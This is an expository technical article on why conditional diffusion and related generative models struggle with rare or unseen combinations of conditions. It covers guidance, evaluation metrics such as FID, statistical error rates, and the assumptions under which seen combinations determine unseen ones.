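# Why conditional generative models fail on rare and unseen combinations of conditions

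## Conditional generators and the combinations they are trained on

A conditional generative model is a machine-learning model that produces new data to match a given condition. The condition can be a discrete label such as a colour, a number such as a person's age, or several of these together. The model learns the distribution $p(x \mid c)$ of data $x$ given a condition $c$, and draws a new sample from it for each request. Two requests for a red cube should give two different pictures, each with a red cube in it.

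A combination is one full setting of all the conditions, for example "red, cube, two objects". The number of possible combinations multiplies with each added condition, so training data usually cover only some of them, and models tend to do worse on the rest. Researchers have studied this problem mostly in images, where a wrong colour or a miscount is easy to detect, and in recent years mostly with diffusion models.

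### How a diffusion model learns to follow a condition

A diffusion model learns to undo noise. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, set out the standard recipe, which begins by mixing a training image $x_0$ with random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

The time $t$ runs from 0, where the image is clean, to a final value where it is almost entirely noise. In the most common version, $\alpha_t$ shrinks as $\sigma_t$ grows. A neural network takes the noised image $x_t$, the time $t$ and the condition $c$ as inputs and predicts the added noise $\epsilon$. Each training step picks images, times and noise at random and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error $\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon\|^2$.

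A network trained to predict noise learns the score, which is the quantity that sampling needs. The score is the gradient of the log density of the noised data, $\nabla_{x_t} \log p_t(x_t \mid c)$, and it points toward more probable images. If $x_0$ were known, the noised image would follow a Gaussian centred on $\alpha_t x_0$, and the gradient of its log density would be $-\epsilon/\sigma_t$. The network is not given $x_0$, so its best prediction under squared error is the average of $\epsilon$ over all the clean images that could have led to $x_t$. Dividing that average by $-\sigma_t$ gives the score of the noised data as a whole. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) gives this relation as $\epsilon_\theta \approx -\sigma_t \nabla_{x_t} \log p_t$.

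That average runs only over training images that carry the condition $c$. If $c$ has a single training image, a network minimizes the training loss for $c$ by always pointing back to that image. If $c$ has none, the loss does not constrain the prediction for $c$. A real network shares its weights across conditions, so its output for an unseen $c$ depends on what carries over from the conditions it was trained on.

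Sampling runs the corruption backwards. The sampler starts from pure noise and takes many small steps, each of which moves the image along the learned score $s_\theta$ and adds a little fresh noise:

$$x_{t-\Delta t} = x_t - \left[f(t)\,x_t - g(t)^2 s_\theta(x_t,t,c)\right]\Delta t + g(t)\sqrt{\Delta t}\;\epsilon$$

The functions $f$ and $g$ are fixed by the choice of $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$. Early diffusion models typically needed 1,000 network evaluations to generate one image. Coarse structure emerges before detail.

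The condition has to reach the network as numbers. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) train small diffusion models on synthetic shapes. They turn each requested value into a vector, called an embedding, and place these vectors in front of the ones that represent patches of the image, so that the network processes both together. A common alternative, adaptive layer normalisation (AdaLN), uses the condition to modulate the network's internal activations. In the first method, an unseen combination is a set of vectors that each occurred in training, but never together.

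Most practical systems add classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans introduced. During training, the procedure replaces the condition with a blank marker at random, usually for about one example in ten. One network thus learns two scores, with and without the condition. When sampling, the user exaggerates the difference between them by a factor $\omega$:

$$\tilde{s}(x_t,t,c) = s_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing) + \omega\left[s_\theta(x_t,t,c) - s_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\right]$$

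At $\omega = 0$ the model ignores the condition, and at $\omega = 1$ it uses the plain conditional score. (Ho and Salimans use a weight $w$ equal to $\omega - 1$, so "no guidance" is 0 in their notation and 1 in many other papers.) By Bayes' rule the bracketed difference equals $\nabla_{x_t} \log p_t(c \mid x_t)$, so $\omega > 1$ pushes the sample toward images that a classifier would assign to $c$ with more confidence. This makes the samples less diverse. In a toy example with three overlapping Gaussian classes, Ho and Salimans found that stronger guidance moved each class away from the others and concentrated most of its mass in a smaller region. Guidance also multiplies any error in the conditional score by $\omega$, such as error that arises when $c$ was rare in training.

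Researchers distinguish two errors in the finished sample: score estimation error, where the learned score differs from the true one, and sampling approximation error, where the sampler does not draw from the distribution that the learned scores define. Coarse steps cause sampling approximation error. Guidance can cause it too, since Lai and colleagues show that even exact scores and exact integration do not guarantee that a guided sampler draws from the reweighted distribution whose scores it follows.

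### How combinations multiply

Burgess and Kim (2018), in the *3D Shapes Dataset*, rendered simple scenes that vary in six ways: floor colour (10 values), wall colour (10), object colour (10), size (8), shape (4) and orientation (15). These 57 values give 480,000 combinations, and the dataset contains each of them exactly once. Adding another factor with ten values would raise the number of values to 67 and the number of combinations to 4.8 million. DeVries, Romero and colleagues (2019), in *On the Evaluation of Conditional GANs*, built a dataset of single two-dimensional shapes on a black background, varied in texture, size, rotation and position. Although the images are simple, there are 2,211,840 of them.

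Outside synthetic datasets, nobody collects every combination, so it matters how a limited number of images is spread over the possible combinations. Coverage is the share of possible combinations that occur in the training data, and density is the number of training examples for each combination that occurs. The number of images equals coverage × possible combinations × density. Sethi and colleagues use a grid of four shapes and eight colours, or 32 combinations. With 10,000 images, 25% coverage gives 1,250 images for each of 8 combinations, while 75% coverage gives about 417 for each of 24. Theoretical error rates indicate how many examples a larger condition requires.

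Numerical conditions leave even fewer training examples per value, because a continuous label may never repeat exactly in a finite dataset. *Modeling and Forecasting Art Movements with CGANs* (2019) describes an extreme case, in which every training image has its own unique label. Its model is a conditional version of a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older design in which a generator produces images and a second network, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. In the conditional version, both networks receive the label. If training reused the existing labels, the generator would learn to copy the one image attached to each. The usual way of feeding in a label also assumes a finite list of labels, but a rotation angle has infinitely many values (*Point Cloud Generation with Continuous Conditioning*, 2022).

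Rounding helps to some extent. In the face dataset UTKFace, a benchmark in *Efficient Covariance-Aware Vicinal Latent Diffusion for Continuous Conditional Image Generation* (2026), ages run from 1 to 60 in whole years, so they repeat, though very unevenly. For a truly continuous label, strict coverage is zero however many images there are, so the gap between neighbouring training labels is the useful measure. Researchers can set this gap in the benchmark RC-49, which shows 49 chair models at 899 angles. *Continuous Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks (cGAN) with Generator Regularization* (2021) describes the original task, in which models train only on angles whose last digit is odd, leaving steps of 0.2 degrees. It also notes that the gaps in real data are often much larger.

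### Uniform, non-uniform and partial support

Two datasets with the same number of images can differ in which combinations they contain and how often each appears. *COIND* (Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) distinguishes three cases using handwritten digits in ten colours. The table shows these cases on a smaller grid, with invented counts totalling 1,200 images in each.

| Support | Red cube | Red sphere | Blue cube | Blue sphere | Coverage |
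|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: all combinations, equally often | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 100% |
| Non-uniform: all combinations, unequally often | 900 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Partial: some combinations never | 400 | 400 | 400 | 0 | 75% |

Real data tend to resemble the lower rows, because the way people select and collect examples correlates attributes that could vary independently. The partial case is a fair test only if every individual attribute value occurs somewhere in training, a requirement Gaudi and colleagues call support cover. In the last row, blue and sphere both do. A model trained without any blue examples could not reasonably be expected to generate a blue sphere. Gaudi and colleagues also require that each training combination have a neighbour in the training set that differs from it in only one attribute. Whether the three seen combinations then determine the fourth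 depends on assumptions about how the labels relate to the image, chiefly conditional independence.

### Interpolation, extrapolation and compositional generalisation

A request for a value not seen in training can test interpolation or extrapolation. Sethi and colleagues train a model on circles whose radius is a whole number of pixels from 5 to 20. Requesting a radius of 12.5 tests interpolation because it lies between training values, while requesting 25 tests extrapolation because it lies outside their range. Neither term applies to a condition whose values have no order, such as shape.

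Compositional generalisation means generating correctly for a combination of values that was absent from training, when each value appeared there separately. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (Farid, Sahay and colleagues, 2025) tests it on photographs of celebrities with three two-valued factors: gender, hair colour and smile. The model trains on four of the eight possible combinations. The training set includes unsmiling blonde women and smiling black-haired men, and the test combinations include unsmiling blond men. The paper grades the difficulty of a test combination by how many factors differ from the nearest training combination, with one at level 1 and two at level 2.

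The terms overlap in the literature. Sethi and colleagues call the compositional case "compositional interpolation". They separately score the harder requests in which one or both of the paired values also fall outside the training range. A model may pass one test and fail the other, and a single average over "unseen conditions" would mix the two results.

### Measuring whether the output is right

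The direct test is to generate an image, measure its attributes and compare them with the request. For synthetic images, simple rules can measure the attributes. To check circle size, Sethi and colleagues separate the circle from the background, compute its radius from its area as $\sqrt{\text{area}/\pi}$, and accept the image if the area shared by the drawn and requested circles is at least 90% of the total area they cover. They allow position errors of up to 2 pixels and rotation errors of up to 5 degrees, but the count must match exactly. Such rules are transparent but can give wrong results. For example, their counting rule looks for connected regions, so it counts two touching objects as one.

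Where no rule is available, researchers train classifiers to recognise the attributes. The conformity score of Gaudi and colleagues is the share of generated images in which classifiers find every requested attribute. For numbers, a regression model can replace the classifier. The 2021 paper on continuous conditional GANs reports the average distance between the requested angle and the angle that a separately trained network predicts from the image. A classifier trained on the same incomplete data as the generator could fail on the same rare combinations, so Farid and colleagues train theirs on all combinations, including those withheld from the generator. Like Gaudi and colleagues, they count an image as correct only if every factor is right, which is a demanding standard when there are many conditions. If a model gets each of six attributes right 95% of the time, and the mistakes are independent,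 only about 74% of its images pass.

The most widely used measure of image generators works differently. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) passes a set of real and a set of generated images through a pretrained image-recognition network called Inception, summarises the resulting features of each set by a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and computes

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

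where $r$ marks the real set and $g$ the generated one. Lower is better. The condition does not appear anywhere in the formula, so a generator that draws excellent red cubes when asked for blue spheres, and the reverse, loses nothing. DeVries and colleagues demonstrated this by copying 10,000 images from their shapes dataset and swapping labels among 30% of the copies, between images that differed in only one attribute. The FID stayed flat even as they made the mismatches larger.

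Diffusion models trained with many wrong labels can still learn what the images look like while losing much of the link between images and labels. In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, Peng and Jin (2025) trained diffusion models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced a growing share of the training labels with random wrong ones. With half of the labels wrong, the share of generated images that a classifier assigned to the requested class fell from 94.1% to 40.6%. FID, which measures how closely generated images match real ones (lower is better), rose only from 3.49 to 3.62. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, that share fell from 65.2% to 17.0%, while FID rose only from 5.38 to 6.28.

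FID also depends only on the mean and covariance of Inception features. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) started from noise and optimised 512 images until their Inception statistics matched those of real photographs. The images were unrecognisable, yet they scored 24.7, against 58.6 for a set of real photographs not used in the optimisation. Ordinary generators do not aim at this target, and even real photographs score badly with so few images, so the experiment is more a stress test than a forecast. Still, it shows that a low FID does not guarantee even recognisable images.

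FID pools images from all conditions, which can hide failures on rare combinations. A combination that accounts for one image in a thousand contributes a thousandth of the mean, so a model can fail on it completely with hardly any effect on the score. If the reference images lack the combination altogether, correct pictures of it can even raise FID. Computing the distance separately for each condition avoids the pooling. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) does this for its target classes, and also reports classifier accuracy and ordinary FID. DeVries and colleagues object that this scales poorly with the number of conditions, and that FID is unreliable on the small samples available for rare combinations. They propose the Fréchet joint distance, which appends an encoding of the condition to the image features before the calculation, so that a mismatch between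 the two can raise the score. It detects only errors in what the label records. When the label gave only the shape, wrong positions changed neither this distance nor FID.

Attribute checks on their own have the opposite fault, because a model that returned the same perfect red cube every time would pass them all. Guidance makes this a practical concern, since a high $\omega$ increases agreement with the condition but reduces variety. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) therefore reports classifier accuracy for agreement with the condition, precision for the realism of individual samples, recall for how much of the real variety the samples reproduce, and FID for the overall match to real data.

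## How many examples a larger condition requires

Each added condition spreads the same number of training images over more combinations. For numerical conditions, this reduces accuracy less than the number of combinations suggests, because photographs of 40-year-olds also help the model learn what 41-year-olds look like. Statistical theory can quantify the remaining effect by giving the rate at which a model's error falls as the training set grows, when the model can rely only on the data changing smoothly with the condition.

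### The rate and its assumptions

Fu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveil Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-free Guidance*, proved such a rate for conditional diffusion models. The output $x$ consists of $d$ numbers, the condition $y$ of $d_y$ numbers between 0 and 1, and the training set of $n$ independent pairs. Their measure of error is the total variation distance: the largest difference between the probabilities that the true and the generated distribution give to any one event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Averaged over training sets and over conditions, the error shrinks at least as fast as

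$$n^{-\beta/(d+d_y+2\beta)}$$

up to a power of $\log n$. The number $\beta$ measures how smooth the density is, in the output and in the condition alike. With $\beta = 2$, for example, its first and second derivatives stay within fixed limits. Smoother densities give faster rates. *Diffusion Models are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators* (2023) had already established the version without conditions, $n^{-s/(d+2s)}$ for smoothness $s$. In this theory, then, conditioning on six numbers costs as much data as generating six more.

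Fu and colleagues assume that the density has the form $p(x \mid y) = e^{-C_2\|x\|^2/2} f(x,y)$, a Gaussian factor multiplied by a smooth function $f$ that never drops below some positive constant. Extreme outputs are therefore very rare, and every output has some probability under every condition. For example, the condition "red cube" would have to give a blue sphere a small probability, which real labels often rule out. Without the positive lower bound on $f$, the exponent they can prove falls to $\beta/(4(d+d_y+\beta))$. They also assume that training finds the exact minimum of the loss among networks of a prescribed size.

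### Where the exponent comes from

The prescribed network size balances two errors. To show what a network can represent, Fu and colleagues approximate the density with polynomials on small cells of the joint space of outputs and conditions. On cells of width $h$, the approximation error is about $h^\beta$. Each dimension multiplies the number of cells by about $1/h$, so covering the space takes about $h^{-(d+d_y)}$ cells, and the network needs about that many parameters, $N$. The squared error of the best available network, called the bias, is therefore about $N^{-2\beta/(d+d_y)}$, which decreases as the network grows.

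The variance moves the other way. Fitting $N$ pieces from $n$ examples leaves a squared error of about $N/n$, because each piece has only $n/N$ examples to go on. The total is smallest, up to constants, where the two are equal:

$$N^{-2\beta/(d+d_y)} = \frac{N}{n} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad N = n^{(d+d_y)/(d+d_y+2\beta)}$$

Substituting this $N$ gives a squared score error of $n^{-2\beta/(d+d_y+2\beta)}$. The total variation distance grows as the square root of the squared score error, which yields the rate above. The network also takes the diffusion time as an input, but time does not count as another dimension because it affects the score only through $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$, which are so smooth that a small network can approximate them.

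### A worked example

For an output with $d = 8$ and smoothness $\beta = 2$, the error with no condition falls as $n^{-2/12} = n^{-1/6}$, so halving it takes $2^6 = 64$ times as much data. With a six-dimensional condition, the error falls as $n^{-2/18} = n^{-1/9}$, and halving it takes $2^9 = 512$ times as much data. The table extends the calculation, leaving out logarithms.

| Condition dimensions | Error falls as | Data to halve it | Network size to halve it | Data × network size |
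|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $n^{-1/6}$ | 64× | 16× | 1,024× |
| 2 | $n^{-1/7}$ | 128× | 32× | 4,096× |
| 6 | $n^{-1/9}$ | 512× | 128× | 65,536× |
| 12 | $n^{-1/12}$ | 4,096× | 1,024× | 4,194,304× |

Each additional dimension of the condition multiplies the data needed for a halving by $2^{1/\beta}$, here about 1.4. The network must also grow, according to the formula for $N$. The last column approximates the compute for one pass through the data, assuming compute per example is proportional to network size. Under the weaker assumptions, without the floor under $f$, halving the proven bound would take about a million times the data with no condition and about four billion times with a six-dimensional condition.

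For the row without a condition, Fu and colleagues prove that no method can do better on every density in the class. For conditional generation, *Conditional Diffusion Models are Minimax-Optimal and Manifold-Adaptive for Conditional Distribution Estimation* (Tang, Lin and Yang, 2024) points to a matching lower bound only where the smoothness in the condition is at most 1. The figure of 512 is therefore sufficient, but neither paper proves that less would fail.

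Fu and colleagues analyse a sampler that runs in continuous time. Zhu (2026), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Fully Discrete Conditional Diffusion Models*, obtained the same rate for a sampler with finitely many steps, and showed that about $n^{2\beta/(d+d_y+2\beta)}$ steps are enough. Halving the error then takes four times as many steps, regardless of the number of conditions. Each step also evaluates a larger network, so with six condition dimensions, generating one sample takes $4 \times 128 = 512$ times as much computation, the same factor by which the data grows. A survey, *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), concludes that the statistical difficulty lies in estimating the score, and that sampling adds little error once the score is accurate. These results apply to plain conditional sampling, and the rates do not cover guidance with $\omega > 1$,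 which aims at a different distribution.

### Discrete labels

A label such as "cube" is not a point on a smooth scale. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory for Conditional Generative Modeling on Multiple Data Sources*, treat each of $K$ labels as a distribution of its own that shares some features with the others. In their simplest case every distribution is a Gaussian in $d$ coordinates, and its mean differs between labels in only $d_1$ of them. One model trained on all the labels has an error of at most about

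$$\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)d_1 + d}{n}}$$

against $\sqrt{Kd/n}$ for $K$ separate models, each trained on its own label's share of the $n$ examples. With 32 labels, 100 coordinates and 20 label-specific ones, the joint model reaches the same bound with less than a quarter of the data.

The saving comes entirely from the 80 shared coordinates, which every example helps to estimate. Only a label's own examples help to estimate its 20 specific coordinates. Adding a condition with ten values turns the 32 labels into 320, and the joint model then needs nine times as much data. Wang and colleagues also trained class-conditional diffusion models on ImageNet photographs. Joint training gave a lower FID than separate training, and the size of the difference depended on the number of classes and how similar they were.

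### Requests far from the training data

All these bounds average the error over conditions, weighting each condition by how often it occurs in training. As with FID, a complete failure on a rare combination therefore barely changes the result. A combination that never occurs in training has no weight, so a model can satisfy the bound whatever it generates for that combination.

Fu and colleagues have a way to pass from the average to a single request $y^\star$. They define a distribution-shift coefficient:

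$$\mathcal{T}(y^\star) = \sup_{s \in \mathcal{F}} \sqrt{\frac{\text{squared score error of } s \text{ at } y^\star}{\text{squared score error of } s \text{ averaged over the training distribution}}}$$

Both errors are totals over all noise levels, and the supremum is over every network $s$ in the class $\mathcal{F}$ that training searches. Multiplying the bound on the average error by $\mathcal{T}(y^\star)$ gives the error bound for $y^\star$.

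If the condition $y^\star$ accounts for a nonzero share $\pi$ of the training examples, the average error is at least $\pi$ times the error at $y^\star$, so the coefficient $\mathcal{T}(y^\star)$ is at most $1/\sqrt{\pi}$. This bound is 10 for a condition that appears in one example in 100, and 100 for one that appears in one in 10,000. In the example with six condition dimensions, making up for a factor of 10 with data alone takes $10^9$ times as much data.

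For a condition that never occurs, $\pi$ is zero and the ceiling disappears. If the class contains a network that is exactly right on every training condition but wrong at $y^\star$, the coefficient is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The coefficient stays finite only if every network that errs at $y^\star$ also errs on some training condition. This can happen when $y^\star$ is close to conditions that occur, or when the network's form ties it to them, as it would if colour and shape could only affect the image separately. Fu and colleagues note that a class of networks insensitive to the difference between $y^\star$ and the training data gives a smaller coefficient than a plain ratio of densities.

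The same coefficient appears in a bound on extrapolation error. Fu and colleagues consider a dataset of samples with measured rewards, such as designs with test scores, and a user who asks the model for a sample with reward $a$. They prove an upper bound, proportional to $\mathcal{T}(a)$, on the gap between $a$ and the average reward of the generated samples. A user would typically ask for a reward at or beyond the top of the data, where examples are scarcest and the coefficient can be largest.

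### Conditions with fewer effective dimensions

The strongest reason for optimism about data requirements is that the number of conditions may greatly overstate their real dimension. Tang and colleagues first separate the smoothness of the density in the output, $\beta_x$, from its smoothness in the condition, $\beta_y$. The total variation error then falls as

$$n^{-1/(2 + d/\beta_x + d_y/\beta_y)}$$

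When the smoothness is equal, this is the rate of Fu and colleagues. Otherwise, conditions that change the output gently add little to the data required. In the worked example, six condition dimensions with $\beta_y = 6$ raise the data needed to halve the error from 64 times to 128 times, while six with $\beta_y = 1$ raise it to 4,096 times.

Tang and colleagues' second theorem replaces the number of coordinates with the intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which values vary. Six measurements that depend on two underlying quantities lie on a two-dimensional surface, and a redundant label adds no dimension. They assume that the outputs for each condition lie on a smooth surface that shifts smoothly with the condition, and that the density on it stays above a positive constant. They switch from total variation to the Wasserstein distance because total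 variation equals 1 even for distributions on two surfaces that nearly coincide. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other.

The error is then the larger of two terms, with $d$ and $d_y$ now standing for intrinsic dimensions:

$$n^{-\frac{1}{2+d_y/\beta_y}} \quad\text{and}\quad n^{-\frac{1+1/\beta_x}{2+d_y/\beta_y+d/\beta_x}}$$

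The left-hand term reflects how well the model learns the overall dependence of the output on the condition, and the right-hand term reflects how well it recovers the detail of each distribution. With smoothness 2 throughout, eight output dimensions and six condition dimensions, halving the error takes 64 times the data. If the conditions vary in only two directions, it takes about 25 times the data, and if the outputs also vary in only two directions, it takes 8 times. In that last case the left-hand term is larger, so the condition alone determines the rate. These figures cannot be compared with those in the table, because Wasserstein and total variation errors are different quantities.

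Correlated conditions therefore take fewer examples to learn, but only where training data exist. Suppose a model trains on children's ages and heights, which rise together. The pairs lie close to a curve, and the theorem bounds only the average error along that curve. A request for a toddler 1.6 metres tall lies far from the curve, so the theorem gives no bound on its error. The correlation that reduces the number of examples needed also keeps such combinations out of the training data.

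A condition can also be a function of the output. In a linear inverse problem, the model reconstructs $x$ from $m$ noisy measurements, $y = Hx + \text{noise}$. Fu and colleagues show that, under restrictions on the noise and on $H$, the rate is $n^{-\beta/(d+2\beta)}$ for any $m$. The distribution-shift coefficient still multiplies this rate, so reconstructing $x$ from an unusual measurement remains hard.

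When an output depends on a high-dimensional condition only through a short summary that is not known in advance, a model can learn that summary from other tasks. *Provable Sample-Efficient Transfer Learning Conditional Diffusion Models via Representation Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) assumes that several tasks share such a summary. The model learns it from large datasets for the source tasks, and a new task then needs only enough data to train the score network on top of it. Developers commonly do something similar when they freeze the part of a system that encodes the condition and train the rest. In one text-to-image system that Cheng and colleagues list, the encoder has 4.7 billion parameters and the score network has 2 to 8 billion. Their main theorem requires the source tasks to be diverse enough that a summary that works for them also works for the new task.

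Results from 2026 extend the case for intrinsic dimension to data that fall into separate clusters, such as distinct classes of image, which a density with a positive floor describes poorly. *Diffusion Models Are Statistically Optimal for Learning Low-Dimensional Multi-Modal Distributions* (Wu and Cai, 2026) studies unconditional models of data lying on several flat subspaces, each with at most $k$ dimensions. About $\varepsilon^{-\max(k,2)}$ examples suffice for a Wasserstein error of $\varepsilon$, without assuming smoothness. For $k = 4$, halving the error takes 16 times the data, regardless of the number of pixels. *Generalization Bounds for Flow-matching Generative Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which the network learns a velocity that carries noise to data. Its error falls roughly as $n^{-1/k}$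 for data of intrinsic dimension $k$ when $k$ is not too small. *Statistical Inference via Generative Models* (2026) notes that flow matching cannot avoid slow rates in high dimensions unless the data have some structure.

### From exact minimisers to actual training

Most of these theorems concern a network with the lowest possible training loss, which no training run is sure to find. Gaur, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Online Sample Complexity for Conditional Diffusion Models*, analyse a finite run of stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure that adjusts a network's weights after each small batch of examples. Their bound, from November 2026, keeps the complexity of the network separate from the number of examples that training consumes. To reach an error of $\varepsilon$, the complexity must grow as

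$$\varepsilon^{-(2 + d/\beta_x + d_y/\beta_y)}$$

in intrinsic dimensions, while the number of examples grows only as $\varepsilon^{-2}$. In the worked example, halving the error takes 512 times the network complexity with a six-dimensional condition and 64 times without one, but four times the examples in both cases. The burden of the condition appears to move from the data to the network.

That reading depends on a strong assumption, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. It requires that, throughout training, the squared gradient of the loss is at least a fixed multiple of how far the loss is above its best value, so that training never stalls at a poor solution. Gaur and colleagues assume this for their networks without proving it. The figure of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ also requires that the constants in the condition and the noise in the gradients do not worsen as the network grows. The analysis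 uses fresh examples for every update, whereas developers usually pass over one fixed dataset many times.

Their main result compares the model's output with a slightly noised version of the data, which is smoother and so easier to learn. They extend it to clean data with the same $\varepsilon^{-2}$ scaling in the number of examples, but the assumption of stable constants looks doubtful there. The lower bound of Fu and colleagues implies that, in the worked example without a condition, no method can reach error $\varepsilon$ on every smooth density with fewer than about $\varepsilon^{-6}$ examples. For the hardest densities, then, the constants must worsen as the network grows, which raises the number of examples required above $\varepsilon^{-2}$.

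### What the rates leave open about trained networks

The formulas describe how requirements scale, but their logarithmic factors alone make them useless for predicting how many images a particular model needs. In the worked example, the bound of Fu and colleagues includes a factor of $(\log n)^{9.5}$. With a million examples and six condition dimensions, $n^{-1/9}$ is about 0.2, but the logarithmic factor is about 70 billion, so the bound is far above 1, the largest value that total variation can take. Even with every other constant set to 1, the bound would drop below 1 only at about $10^{233}$ examples.

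The rates also describe the hardest density in a broad class, and actual data may be much easier. Wu and Cai suggest that such worst-case bounds may be overly pessimistic for structured data. Their estimator was constructed for the proof and is not a trained neural network, so their result shows what accuracy the data allow but not whether a network reaches it. The smoothness $\beta$ is also unknown, because the density cannot be observed directly.

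The theorem also differs from practice in network size. In the theorem, $N$ grows more slowly than the number of examples, which stops the network from fitting chance details of its training set. Without such a limit, a network that minimised its loss exactly would reproduce its training images. Developers choose network sizes on other grounds, and whether a large network memorises or generalises then depends on details of its training that do not appear in the rate. Whether it generates a combination with no examples well or badly also depends on such details, since the worst-case rate allows both.

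## When seen combinations determine unseen ones

The worst-case rates don't rule out any output for a combination with no training examples. Predicting that combination from the seen ones requires an assumption about how the labels shape the output. A toy dataset, in which each example is two numbers instead of an image, shows how much the prediction depends on that assumption.

Suppose that red cubes follow a Gaussian distribution with mean (0, 0), blue cubes one with mean (2, 0), and red spheres one with mean (0, 3). All three have the identity matrix as covariance, so the two numbers vary independently with variance 1. The training data contain no blue spheres. One natural model adds a colour term and a shape term in the log density:

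$$\log p(x \mid a,b) = f_a(x) + g_b(x) - \log Z_{ab}$$

Here $a$ is the colour, $b$ is the shape, and $Z_{ab}$ is the constant that makes the total probability 1. Adding the log densities of blue cubes and red spheres and subtracting that of red cubes leaves the blue term plus the sphere term. For the three Gaussians this gives, up to a constant,

$$-\tfrac12\|x-(2,0)\|^2-\tfrac12\|x-(0,3)\|^2+\tfrac12\|x\|^2=-\tfrac12\|x-(2,3)\|^2$$

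so the additive model puts blue spheres in a Gaussian with mean (2, 3).

Now let the mean be $(2u,3v)+uv\,\delta$, where $u$ is 1 for blue and 0 for red, $v$ is 1 for a sphere and 0 for a cube, and $\delta$ is any pair of numbers. The product $uv$ is zero in all three seen cells, so this model fits them as well as the additive model does. Its mean for blue spheres is $(2,3)+\delta$, which can be any point. More examples of the seen cells would not help, because the training loss does not depend on $\delta$.

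### Two identities that are easy to confuse

The additive form gives the missing density as a product relative to a reference cell $(a_0,b_0)$, here the red cube:

$$p(x\mid a,b)\;\propto\;\frac{p(x\mid a,b_0)\;p(x\mid a_0,b)}{p(x\mid a_0,b_0)}$$

Every factor in this reference-cell identity is the density of one full combination, so all three can come straight from the training data.

The single-label identity starts instead from conditional independence, the assumption that once the output is known, one label says nothing more about another. Bayes' rule then gives

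$$p(x\mid a,b)=\frac{p(a,b\mid x)\,p(x)}{p(a,b)}=\frac{p(a\mid x)\,p(b\mid x)\,p(x)}{p(a,b)}\;\propto\;\frac{p(x\mid a)\,p(x\mid b)}{p(x)}$$

where the last step applies Bayes' rule again to each label. The factor $p(x\mid \text{blue})$ is the distribution of all blue objects, whatever their shape. Gaudi and colleagues justify the assumption for images by supposing that each attribute leaves its own recoverable trace. Someone who can already read the colour and the shape off the picture learns nothing about the shape from being told the colour.

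Taking logarithms and then the gradient with respect to $x$ removes the constants and turns both products into sums of scores:

$$s(x\mid a,b)=s(x\mid a,b_0)+s(x\mid a_0,b)-s(x\mid a_0,b_0)$$

$$s(x\mid a,b)=s(x\mid a)+s(x\mid b)-s(x)$$

These sums are exact for clean data, but adding noise generally breaks them, which causes errors when a sampler uses them.

The difference between the two matters when a cell is missing. The blue objects should include spheres, but in the toy training data all blue objects are cubes and all spheres are red. If the three seen cells are equally common, putting these training distributions into the single-label identity gives a density that peaks near (1.3, 1.7), roughly in the middle of the four cells. With all four cells present in equal numbers, the same formula gives (2, 3). Gaudi and colleagues note more generally that when labels are correlated in the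 training data, a model learns the wrong single-label distributions for the identity. Their remedy is to impose independence during training.

Conditional independence in the full population implies the additive form. If this independence holds and the densities are positive everywhere, a user could therefore combine the seen cells directly instead of using the faulty averages.

### The causal argument for double perturbations

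In biology the conditions are often perturbations, such as drugs or disabled genes, and researchers want to predict the effect of two at once from experiments with each alone. Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, derive the reference-cell identity for this case from assumptions about causes. Suppose that the outcome has an upstream part $x_1$ and a downstream part $x_2$ that responds to it. The untreated control then has the density $P^0(x_1)\,P^0(x_2\mid x_1)$. The first perturbation changes only how $x_1$ arises, and the second changes only how $x_2$ responds to $x_1$:

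$$P^{1}(x)=P^{1}(x_1)\,P^0(x_2\mid x_1),\qquad P^{2}(x)=P^0(x_1)\,P^{2}(x_2\mid x_1)$$

If each change stays the same in the presence of the other, the double perturbation has the density $P^{1}(x_1)\,P^{2}(x_2\mid x_1)$. Multiplying the two single-perturbation densities and dividing by the control gives exactly this, because both control factors cancel:

$$P^{12}(x)=\frac{P^{1}(x)\,P^{2}(x)}{P^{0}(x)}$$

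The identity can hold even when average effects do not add. Suppose the first drug raises the average of $x_1$ from 1 to 3. Without the second drug, $x_2$ equals $x_1$ plus zero-mean noise, and with it, $x_2$ equals $2x_1$ plus the same kind of noise. The average of $x_2$ is then 1 in the control, 3 with the first drug, 2 with the second and 6 with both. Adding the two drugs' separate effects to the control average would predict 4, but the identity gives 6.

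The argument extends to more perturbations. With ten drugs that each act on a separate mechanism, the control and ten single-drug experiments determine the outcomes for all 1,024 subsets of the drugs. Soiffer and colleagues note that the mechanisms may be separate only in some unknown representation of the data.

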